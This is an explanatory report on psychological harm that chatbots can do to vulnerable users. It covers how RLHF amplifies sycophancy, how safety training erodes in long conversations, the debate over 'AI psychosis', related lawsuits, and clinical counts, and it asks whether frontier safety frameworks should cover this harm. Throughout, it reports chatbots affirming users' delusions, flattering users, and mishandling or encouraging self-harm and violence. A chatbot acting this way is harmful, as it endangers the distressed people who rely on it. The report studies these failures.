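# Psychological harm to vulnerable users of AI chatbots, and whether frontier safety frameworks should cover it

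## Chatbots, long conversations and company safety frameworks

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most people use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for writing, study, programming or looking things up. Some people also talk to them about their own lives, for hours at a stretch or daily over months, and some of these users have come to harm. Their delusions deepened, a suicidal crisis went badly, or they came to depend on the chatbot. Researchers disagree about how far the chatbots caused these harms. Psychological harm here means lasting damage to a person's mental health, grip on reality or ability to live their life, and it includes self-harm and suicide. The main concern is for vulnerable users, people whose age, illness, state of mind or circumstances make harm more likely or more serious.

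The companies that build the most capable AI models already have safety frameworks for dangers grave enough to delay a product. They wrote these frameworks with biological weapons and similar catastrophes in mind. Whether the frameworks should also cover psychological harm depends partly on how chatbots work and partly on what the frameworks are for.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface,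 web access and other software.

Developers train the model in two main stages. In pre-training, it processes billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from the internet, and its internal settings are adjusted until it predicts such material well. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a useful assistant, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and gives any reply a score. The developer then adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for differing too much from the pre-trained version.

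A chatbot's manner comes largely from what human raters approved of, which usually makes it more helpful. But approval is an imperfect guide to what is good for someone, and raters, like other people, tend to enjoy being agreed with.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user even when doing so is inaccurate or against the user's interests. In a harmless example from Bengio and colleagues, a user shares a haiku whose last line has six syllables instead of five, and the model praises its haunting atmosphere without mentioning the mistake.

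Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on human approval makes this worse. They take messages in which the user holds a false belief, and sort the possible replies into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. Let p be the share of endorsing replies before post-training. Let R₁ be the average score that the reward model gives to endorsing replies, and R₀ the average for correcting ones. If β stands for the strength of the training, and the training is light, the share of endorsing replies changes by roughly

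β × p(1 − p) × (R₁ − R₀).

The last factor determines the direction of the change. Training makes the model more sycophantic if raters have on average favoured agreement, so that R₁ exceeds R₀, and less sycophantic if they have favoured correction. The middle factor, p(1 − p), is largest when the model is equally likely to endorse or correct the belief. It is 0.25 for such a model, but about 0.01 for one that would correct the belief 99 times in 100, so the same difference in average scores changes the first model's behaviour about twenty-five times as much. Under heavier training, the averages become a less reliable guide because a few endorsing replies with extremely high scores can outweigh the rest.

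Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that such tilts were common and that they shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered. They also derived a remedy, a penalty on agreement built into the reward, which suggests that a developer can train on human approval without making the model more sycophantic. However, their definition of sycophancy covers only agreement with a false belief, while other researchers also count emotional validation, uncritical moral endorsement and a reluctance to push back. The wider definition matters more in conversations about a person's own life, where there is often no fact to check the reply against.

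### Why the hundredth turn differs from the first

At each turn of a conversation, the software gives the model the exchange so far, including the chatbot's replies, and the model continues that text. The model does not learn from the conversation while it is happening. The most text it can take in at once is called its context window. Recent models have windows of more than a million tokens, enough for a very long chat history and plenty of other material about the user, as Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*.

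Many chatbots also have a stored memory that carries over between conversations. *Recalling Too Well* (2026), a study of sycophancy in such systems, describes how this works. The software extracts short snippets from a conversation and stores them. When the user returns, it retrieves the snippets that look relevant and inserts them into the context window. The model therefore starts even a new chat with notes on who the user is and what they believe.

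At the first turn of a conversation, the model's input is the developer's standing instructions and one message from the user. By the hundredth turn, it also includes the ninety-nine earlier exchanges, with every reply in which the model went along with the user, and the next reply is likely to be consistent with them. Sustained interaction, meaning very long conversations or repeated use over weeks and months, can therefore bring out behaviour that a single question would not.

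Jain and colleagues tested part of this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American college students used the study's chatbot for their everyday queries, each in one continuous conversation averaging 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without a student's history in the context window, and had another language model judge whether each reply found any fault with the person asking. A memory profile distilled from the student's chats was associated with a 45% rise in agreeable replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% from Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% from GPT 4.1 Mini. Agreeable replies from Llama 4 Scout rose 25% with the raw conversation but did not change significantly with the profile. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either.

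The differences between models are probably the most useful part of that result. Context often increases sycophancy, but not always, and the newest OpenAI model tested held steady. All five models are now old by the field's standards, and the students were not a sample of people in distress. Two of the models also became more agreeable after synthetic conversations unrelated to the user, so part of the effect seems to come from the presence of earlier text rather than from information about the user.

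Long conversations can weaken other trained behaviour too. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier work in which models handled a string of requests much worse than single ones, and in which persuasion over several turns changed the positions they expressed. In an August 2025 blog post, quoted in the news article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, OpenAI acknowledged a version of the problem in its own product, writing that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". Its example was a chatbot that correctly points a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaches its safeguards.

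Even if training held up perfectly, another difficulty would remain, because the same words can mean different things at different points in a conversation. A request for help with a goodbye letter is routine from someone changing jobs but alarming from someone who spoke of suicide an hour earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training meant to connect such signals within a chat. Because the signals may appear in separate chats, the company also introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs. It keeps these notes for a limited time and separately from the memory that personalises replies.

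### Assistants and companion apps

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general-purpose assistants, unlike companion apps. Bengio and colleagues define AI companions as chatbots designed to engage users emotionally, often in an intimate role such as friend or partner, and report that some have tens of millions of active users.

The two kinds of product are designed for different uses, but people do not always use them as intended. Some become attached to an assistant they first opened for work. Sycophancy and the effects of long context can also arise in either kind of product, since both run on language models.

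The distinction matters more for deciding who is responsible. The policies described below come from the developers of the most capable models. A companion app's maker may rent its model from one of these developers. The developer's policy can then cover the model, but not necessarily the character, the reminders to come back or the marketing that the app maker adds.

### What a frontier safety framework does

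A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for finding and managing the most severe risks of its most capable models. Sixteen companies agreed to write one at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published theirs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The frameworks differ a good deal in detail, but many rest on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to take certain precautions before going further if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability.

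Biological weapons are the standard example. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows the whole sequence.

OpenAI first names a risk. In biology, one such risk is that terrorists without state backing use a model to help them make and release a known biological agent. OpenAI then sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the framework requires further safeguards or a halt. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

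OpenAI then tests the model. Specialists have written evaluations that cover the making of a weapon from the first idea to its release, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out how much a determined attacker could extract. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The group can ask for deeper study before it decides.

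If the model has crossed that threshold, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before release and show how well each one works. These might be refusals that withstand attempts to trick the model, monitoring that catches misuse early, or limits on who gets access. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. If they don't, it can recommend stronger safeguards or different terms of release. The company's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee, and OpenAI commits to not releasing the model until the safeguards are sufficient. If a model crosses a higher threshold, "Critical", OpenAI must also stop developing it further. Evaluation, senior review, required safeguards, and delay or refusal of release together make up the escalation process.

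Developers do not always wait for proof that a model has reached a risk threshold before adding safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a more recent case. Anthropic judged that its Claude Mythos/Fable 5 model met the threshold for known kinds of weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and it added protective measures for both.

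In May 2026 OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August OpenAI was rewriting the document, most of which dates from 2023, saying it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. OpenAI had by then paused work on a model called Astra, which it thought might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

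### The question

Companies already test for psychological harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for instance, gives results on mental health and on emotional reliance, which is attachment to a chatbot strong enough to displace human relationships or impair daily life. OpenAI calls these tests "baseline safety evaluations", part of its ordinary safety work, and its 2025 framework attaches no capability threshold to them.

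If frontier safety frameworks covered psychological harm to vulnerable users, companies would handle it as they handle help with a biological weapon. They would name the risk, set a threshold in advance, run tests, require safeguards, and hold back a release if the safeguards fell short. Almost any fluent model can agree with a delusion, so the threshold would have to describe how the model tends to respond to a distressed person. Tests would have to follow a conversation over many turns. The frameworks are also aimed at severe harm, which OpenAI's 2025 version defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas psychological harm reaches people one at a time.

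There are three main answers to whether frontier safety frameworks should cover psychological harm. Full inclusion would make it a category of its own that could stop a release. A lower tier would keep it in the frameworks and require tests and safeguards, but only catastrophic risks could stop a release. A separate process would limit the frameworks to catastrophic risks and handle psychological harm under its own rules.

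## What counts as psychological harm from a chatbot

News reports of harm from chatbots describe events as different as a man killing his mother while deluded, a teenager withdrawing from his family to talk to a fictional character, and a subscriber missing an old version of ChatGPT. A company that wanted to test for psychological harm, or set a threshold for it, would have to decide which of these to count.

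Psychological harm means lasting damage, so a bad evening, an odd opinion or affection for a chatbot does not count. The five main kinds, which often overlap in one person, are reinforced delusion or mania, mishandled or encouraged self-harm, emotional reliance, distress when a chatbot changes or disappears, and injury to other people by a deluded user.

### Where harm begins

Reinforced delusion has drawn the most attention. DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, defines a delusion as a fixed belief that conflicting evidence does not change. Nielsen and Osler point out in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) that this definition cannot cleanly separate delusions from religious experience, superstition or conspiracy theories. In their account, a person with psychosis has become estranged from the reality other people share and no longer sees how strange their own view looks. This becomes a psychiatric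 concern only if the person is also suffering or unable to function. By that standard, someone can pick up eccentric ideas from ChatGPT without being ill.

CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* describes a case near the line between a mistaken belief and a delusion. One evening in April 2025, a 54-year-old ChatGPT user in Los Angeles went to the beach for a date with a supposed soulmate, a writer named Aven, but nobody came. Her expectation was mistaken, but whether it was also a delusion depends more on what she continued to believe afterwards than on how unlikely the date was.

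Mania is abnormally high mood and energy, usually with little sleep and poor judgement, and can occur with or without delusions. A chatbot that is available all night and praises every plan could plausibly make it worse. People can lose their savings or job during a manic episode, whereas ordinary enthusiasm for a project tends to fade when the person gets tired or a friend objects.

A chatbot may mishandle a self-harm crisis, for instance by missing a warning sign and carrying on with the task, or it may encourage the person by treating death as a reasonable choice. A conversation is harmful when it adds to the person's danger or keeps them from help they would otherwise have had. Telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts is not harmful in itself. Developers can test replies before release, but harm is defined by what happens to the person. Because a dangerous reply may hurt nobody, and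 a person may die even after a conversation in which every reply was sound, dangerous replies and harm to users need to be recorded separately.

Emotional reliance on a chatbot is best judged by its effect on the rest of the user's life. The strength of the feeling is a poor guide, since Nielsen and Osler argue that falling in love with a chatbot is a predictable, and perhaps appropriate, response to a system that a company built to win affection and trust. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) suggest that clinicians take a "technological history", asking how long and how late at night a patient talks to the chatbot, whether the patient believes it is sentient, and whether its replies have shaped important decisions. Two further questions best separate reliance from harmless attachment: whether work, relationships and self-care have suffered, and how the patient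 copes with a period without the chatbot.

Some users grieve when a company changes or withdraws a chatbot. Nielsen and Osler describe people who felt that an update had "lobotomised" or "killed" a companion. This grief is painful, but most grief passes, and it becomes psychological harm only if it leads to lasting illness or a crisis. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) includes an extreme case, a 35-year-old man in Florida diagnosed with bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. He grew attached to a ChatGPT persona he called Juliette, became convinced that it was sentient and that OpenAI had killed it, and turned violent towards his father and the police. His grief rested on a delusion, unlike that of a customer who simply preferred the older product.

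A user's psychological harm can also lead the user to injure other people. Unlike with the other kinds of harm, the victim may never have used the chatbot, and the injury may be physical. The injury is a consequence of the user's psychological harm, although a victim who lives in fear may suffer psychological harm too. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in California, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her former boyfriend's delusions about her and that he had used it to harass her. A judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The temporary protective order did not settle whether the chatbot had made him worse. This category excludes people who plan violence with a clear mind and use a chatbot as a tool, which is ordinary misuse.

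The five kinds do not cover every harm. Au Yeung and colleagues warn that chatbots may also validate distorted beliefs about weight in people with eating disorders, or endlessly reassure people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, which can worsen their symptoms. In both cases, the harm would meet the definition if it lasted.

### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Journalists and some researchers use "AI psychosis" for psychotic symptoms linked to chatbot use, but it is not a diagnosis. Hudon and Stip (2025) use the term only as a descriptive label in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"*, and many clinicians dislike even that use.

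Some researchers prefer the term "AI-associated delusions" to "psychosis" because the reported cases don't show the full range of psychotic symptoms. Au Yeung and colleagues compared reported cases with the standard symptoms of psychosis and found that delusions were by far the most common feature. Hallucinations were rare, and classic disordered speech was not prominent. Some users had withdrawn from other people but redirected their social life towards the chatbot, whereas the withdrawal typical of schizophrenia involves a loss of interest in company altogether. Three themes recurred in the delusions: a spiritual awakening or hidden truth, a sentient or godlike AI, and a romance that the AI supposedly returned.

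Nielsen and Osler object that the label groups patients by what their delusions are about. A conviction that the neighbours are spying can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which may need different treatments. A doctor likewise learns little about the underlying illness from knowing that a delusion concerns a chatbot. Delusions about machines are also not new. One of the oldest detailed accounts of what looks like schizophrenia, from 1810, describes a man who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, note that people with psychosis have long worked books, films, music and new technologies into their beliefs.

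Unlike a loom or a television, a chatbot replies to its user. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that it can help the user build and elaborate a delusion, sentence by sentence, in a way that earlier technology could not. The nearest precedent in psychiatry is *folie à deux*, in which one person passes a delusion to another. Nielsen and Osler find the comparison figurative at best, because a chatbot has no mind to be deluded. They are right about that, but a chatbot can still harm the user by repeating and extending a false belief it does not hold.

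The term "AI-induced psychosis" is also a problem because it implies a cause that the evidence has not established. Nielsen and Osler compare it to "job loss psychosis". Losing a job may well contribute to a breakdown, but psychiatrists do not name the illness after it.

A recognised category could also have benefits. Au Yeung and colleagues note that problem gaming drew attention after gaming disorder entered the diagnostic manuals. A shared definition would let researchers count and compare cases, and it might prompt doctors to ask new patients about chatbots. It could also put pressure on companies to act, a benefit that even Nielsen and Osler acknowledge. But Au Yeung and colleagues also note the stigma of the word and the chance that people will reinterpret their own experiences to fit a label they found online.

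The disagreement over how to define AI psychosis has narrowed. In 2025 Au Yeung and others defined it as the onset or worsening of adverse psychological or psychiatric symptoms. Nielsen and Osler criticised this definition because it would have included worry and insomnia. By August 2026 Au Yeung and colleagues had restricted the definition to psychotic symptoms and changed the name to "AI-associated psychosis" to avoid asserting a cause. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether such a category would be useful, and there is too little research on patients to settle it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on the subject, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on invented scenarios.

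The label is a poor basis for a safety framework because it is too vague to test for and leaves out suicidal crises and emotional reliance in people who are not psychotic. A developer can measure how often a model affirms a delusional claim without diagnosing the user.

### Catalyst, amplifier and object

John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, would ask what the chatbot did in a case instead of whether the case is AI psychosis. He described a scheme for this, devised with two co-authors, in an interview for Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026). A chatbot is a catalyst if it triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness, an amplifier if it worsens symptoms in someone with such a history, and an object if the delusion is about the chatbot itself, for instance that it is conscious or has supernatural powers.

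A chatbot can play more than one of these roles at once, because "catalyst" and "amplifier" describe a cause while "object" describes the content of a belief. Torous gives the example of a person who is developing schizophrenia and decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. The chatbot is the object of the delusion, but taking it away would probably not stop the illness. A chatbot acts as an amplifier when a patient who has been managing an illness well starts an all-night romance with it and loses sleep and company as a result.

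Amplifier cases are the easiest to recognise because the user's mental health history is on record. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) includes the case of an adult with bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress who used a chatbot as a mental health aid. Heavy use preceded escalating "New Age" delusions. The chatbot encouraged the user to cut off people who were trying to help, and the user was eventually hospitalised with psychosis.

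Catalyst cases are much harder to prove, and Torous thinks they are very rare. One possible case, also in *Lost in Delusion*, is a 26-year-old woman who developed psychosis for the first time while trying to "digitally resurrect" a dead sibling through a chatbot. She had just gone 36 hours short of sleep and had resumed taking stimulants, and either can bring on psychosis without a chatbot. Her doctors could date the onset, but they could not determine whether she would have developed psychosis without the conversations.

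The Harvard scheme has a fourth role, co-author, for a chatbot that helps develop a story that leads the user to act. The example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a "girlfriend" called Sarai on the companion app Replika. When he described his plan, the chatbot called it "very wise". *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) recounts that after his arrest, clinicians judged that he was suffering from psychosis. The case is unusually well documented because the messages became part of a criminal court's record. But Chail was the defendant, and the court did not have to decide whether Replika was at fault.

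The distinction also affects which safeguards could help. If the danger is amplification, an assistant could respond more cautiously once a user mentions a diagnosis. Preventing a model from claiming to be conscious may help in cases where the chatbot is the object. A user with no history has no diagnosis to mention, so protection against a catalyst would have to apply to everyone.

### What the plaintiffs allege and what the courts have decided

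Most of the best-known cases have become lawsuits, and lawsuits produce evidence of uneven quality. A complaint gives only the plaintiff's side, and the plaintiff's lawyers choose which messages to quote. A full chat log is better evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but it can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot. A judge who refuses to dismiss a case has usually assumed that the allegations are true and considered only whether the law would then offer a remedy.

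Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after intensive conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleges that he had become dependent on the chatbot and that it encouraged his death. In their last exchange, the chatbot asked him to come home, which out of context would read as romantic role-play. The allegations describe emotional reliance and a suicidal crisis, neither of which requires a break with reality, though writers often list the case as AI psychosis.

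In 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed Garcia's product liability claims against Character.AI, its founders and Google to proceed, but dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The companies had argued that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Futurism quotes Conway as replying that they failed to articulate "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". In July 2025 she refused to let them appeal at that stage, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). In January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle a group of lawsuits over teenagers' mental health, including Garcia's. A settlement sets no precedent, as AI Productivity notes, and there was no verdict on whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death.

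Adam Raine, who was 16, used ChatGPT, a general assistant with no fictional character. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). They allege that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" over thousands of pages of conversation. In its answer to the court, OpenAI denied that the chatbot caused his death and said it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate, since a chatbot can recommend a hotline in one reply and breach its safeguards in another. If the parents' account is right, this is a case of a chatbot encouraging self-harm in a user who was not delusional.

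The complaint over the death of Zane Shamblin, aged 23, is less open to interpretation. On the morning he died, he indicated to ChatGPT that it was time to end his life. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes ChatGPT's reply, which was an affectionate farewell. That reply mishandled an emergency, whatever else the conversation contained.

Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, survived, and his case is better documented. In August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman of *The New York Times* analysed the transcript of his three weeks of conversations with ChatGPT that May. Brooks had come to believe that he and the chatbot had discovered a new kind of mathematics, powerful enough to break the encryption that protects the internet. He asked more than 50 times whether it was real, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. He stopped believing it after he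 asked a rival chatbot, Gemini, about it.

Brooks had no history of mental illness, so ChatGPT may have been a catalyst in his case. But he kept looking for contrary evidence and changed his mind when he found it, so he may never have had a delusion by the strict definition. He still spent weeks believing something false, and he alleges in his lawsuit that ChatGPT injured him. If that injury lasted, it counts as psychological harm whether or not a psychiatrist would have called his belief a delusion. The transcript is good evidence that ChatGPT repeatedly affirmed his error, but weaker evidence of how long the damage lasted.

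Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. He had posted recordings of some of his chats online. The administrator of his estate alleges that ChatGPT assured him he was not crazy, convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him, and told him that his love had brought the program to life. If that is true, the chatbot was an object of his delusions and also contributed to them. It is harder to tell whether it started them or amplified them. He had gone through a divorce and struggled with alcohol, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, but neither amounts to a history of psychosis.

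Adams's estate sued in California state court over her killing, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court over his suicide. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second case, arguing that the first raised the same issues. He refused in April 2026, reasoning that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's. The distinction between harm to the user and harm to a third party therefore already has legal consequences, although the ruling decided only that both cases could continue.

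The Raine, Shamblin, Brooks and Adams cases are now part of one proceeding. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (3 February 2026) brought together twelve lawsuits from across California. OpenAI supported the move, while Raine's father and the bank that represents Adams's estate opposed it. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more, in litigation that could last years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). These steps are procedural and don't decide whether ChatGPT caused a death or an illness.

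More suits followed in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe four more private complaints, which the lawyers expect will be added to the California proceeding, and separate actions by eight state attorneys general. Florida had already sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. They could win on that point without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death, so a victory might not settle the medical question.

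### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

The plaintiffs' lawyers say in the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* that the California cases arise from GPT-4o. Many users loved the model. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days, after an outcry. It withdrew GPT-4o from ordinary ChatGPT accounts in February 2026.

In 2025, some users protested that GPT-5 was cold, and within weeks OpenAI made it friendlier. Nielsen and Osler suspect that OpenAI did this because of commercial pressure, since flattery keeps people using a product. They may be right, but OpenAI could also have reasonably concluded that it had overcorrected, because a model can have a warm tone without endorsing false beliefs.

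Most of the public grief over the removal of GPT-4o would not count as psychological harm, because annoyance or sadness at losing a valued product is ordinary distress. For a smaller group, the model may have been a main source of company, and losing it could have caused them lasting damage. The evidence on that group is weak. It consists largely of what users chose to post, without the medical records or full transcripts that exist in some of the other cases, and angry or heartbroken users are the most likely to post.

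The episode also suggests that withdrawing a model is not always the cautious choice. If GPT-4o reinforced delusions, keeping it available put more people at risk, but removing it could harm users who had come to rely on it. A company can reduce the harm of removal with notice, a gradual transition and support for people in distress. It would still need to distinguish users who had only lost a favourite product from those who could no longer manage without it.

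## Who is vulnerable and how many people are affected

Some people are vulnerable to harm from chatbots for decades because of an illness such as schizophrenia, and others for a few weeks after a death in the family. Adolescents face risks that most adults have outgrown. Counts of the people affected range from 28 patients at one American medical centre in more than three years to over a million ChatGPT users in one week. They differ mostly because researchers counted different things.

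### Lasting, passing and developmental vulnerability

Lasting vulnerability comes from long-term conditions, above all bipolar disorder and psychotic disorders such as schizophrenia. People with these illnesses can be well for years but are still more likely than others to lose touch with reality again, and a chatbot that agrees with a delusion as it forms may add to the danger. Other long-term conditions raise the risk of other harms. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes a colleague's patient who worries about her health and asks ChatGPT about the same ache or pain 20 times a day (*Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, UCSF Magazine). Each reply is suitably reassuring, but no one is there to notice the pattern, and the repetition could make her anxiety worse.

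Vulnerability can be temporary, lasting days, weeks or months. A first psychotic episode may be the start of a lasting illness, but the person has no diagnosis of psychosis yet and often does not know that anything is wrong. In Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), Julia Sheffield, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, explains that developing psychosis feels confusing and odd, which leaves people "hungry for answers". A chatbot offers answers at any hour, and a sycophantic one is likely to confirm what the person already half believes.

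Bereavement and lack of sleep can also make someone temporarily vulnerable, particularly in combination. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports the case of the woman who tried to "digitally resurrect" her brother. He had died three years earlier, according to López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, but her sleepless nights were recent. She had also worked on large language models, which suggests that knowing how a chatbot produces its replies may not be much protection.

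Teenagers are vulnerable because they are still developing. They have less experience to judge advice against, and they depend on adults to notice when something is wrong. Schizophrenia and bipolar disorder also tend to begin in the late teens or twenties, so many people start using chatbots at about the age when a first episode is most likely. In an interview with Gavin in *AI and psychosis*, Stephan Taylor, a University of Michigan psychiatrist who has treated psychosis for decades, warns of the risk to people who are already vulnerable, especially teenagers and young adults.

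A company usually knows none of this about a user and has to judge vulnerability from the conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, introduced a four-level scale for this. Vulnerability is rated "none" if the user is stable and has adequate support, "mild" if they are coping with ordinary stress, "moderate" if they are in acute distress, going through a major upheaval or showing impaired judgement, and "severe" if they are in acute crisis or imminent danger.

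The scale doesn't require a diagnosis, and the same person can score "severe" in March and "none" in June. It therefore works well for temporary vulnerability but much less well for lasting vulnerability, because a person with schizophrenia who is currently well and asks for a recipe looks like any other user.

### Whether heavy use can make a healthy person vulnerable

If heavy chatbot use can itself make people vulnerable, vulnerable users are not a fixed minority whom a company could identify and treat with extra care.

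*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article on how to assess chatbot safety, describes a minority of users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. Compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people may come first. Sleep loss and isolation are themselves risk factors, and someone who began with good sleep and several friends could be short of both after two months of late-night conversations. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) provisionally propose a similar mechanism, in which a user's existing vulnerabilities and pattern of use interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up.

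Sarma points out that heavy chatbot use may be an early sign of illness rather than a cause. One of his patients, who has bipolar disorder, takes a lot of showers during manic episodes, and the showers are an early sign of the mania. Sarma also raises the possibility that some people would have become ill anyway, but that the chatbot made the episode worse or brought it forward. He thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis or mania in someone with no underlying risk, though he adds that nobody knows for sure.

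These explanations predict different orders of events. If chatbot use creates vulnerability, long conversations should come before lost sleep and withdrawal from friends. If heavy use is a symptom, changes in sleep or mood should come first. Medical notes seldom date the conversations or the symptoms precisely enough to show which came first. Sarma's group is inviting patients at UCSF clinics to share their timestamped chat logs, and will compare them with what doctors know about the patients' health.

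It is plausible, but unproven, that heavy use can make a healthy person vulnerable to psychosis. Even if Sarma's doubts are right, the idea of a fixed vulnerable subgroup is doubtful, because an underlying risk of psychosis often stays hidden until the first episode. Vulnerability to a suicidal crisis or to emotional reliance is even less fixed, since a divorce or a lost job can bring it on in people with no psychiatric history. The number of people vulnerable at some point in a year must therefore be larger than the number vulnerable today, so no single percentage describes both.

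### Patients in Tennessee and Denmark

The best clinical count so far comes from Vanderbilt. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched for words related to AI in the notes of patients who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and mid-April 2026. They kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Two raters then read the notes to judge what part, if any, a chatbot had played.

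This screening left 73 of the 215,712 patients. The raters judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 of them, or about one in 7,700 of all the patients (0.013%). Another 17 had used a chatbot harmlessly, for instance to look up recipes. The last 28 had delusions that involved AI, but their notes did not record any chatbot use, which suggests that AI can feature in delusions without it.

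Of the 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, so they had no earlier diagnosis of psychosis to mention to a chatbot. By comparison, 18% of patients whose chatbot use was harmless and 29% of those who had only delusions about AI were in their first episode. The groups are small, but the differences are larger than chance alone would be likely to produce. The 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened were also young, with a median age of 27.5.

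The typical patient seems to have had an existing mental health problem before becoming psychotic for the first time. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, 24 of outpatient treatment and 16 of admission to a psychiatric hospital, although some of that treatment may have followed the episode. The raters' classifications fit this pattern. Using the Harvard scheme, they classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases (64%), the object of the delusion in six and a catalyst in only three. One case fitted no category, and none fitted "co-author".

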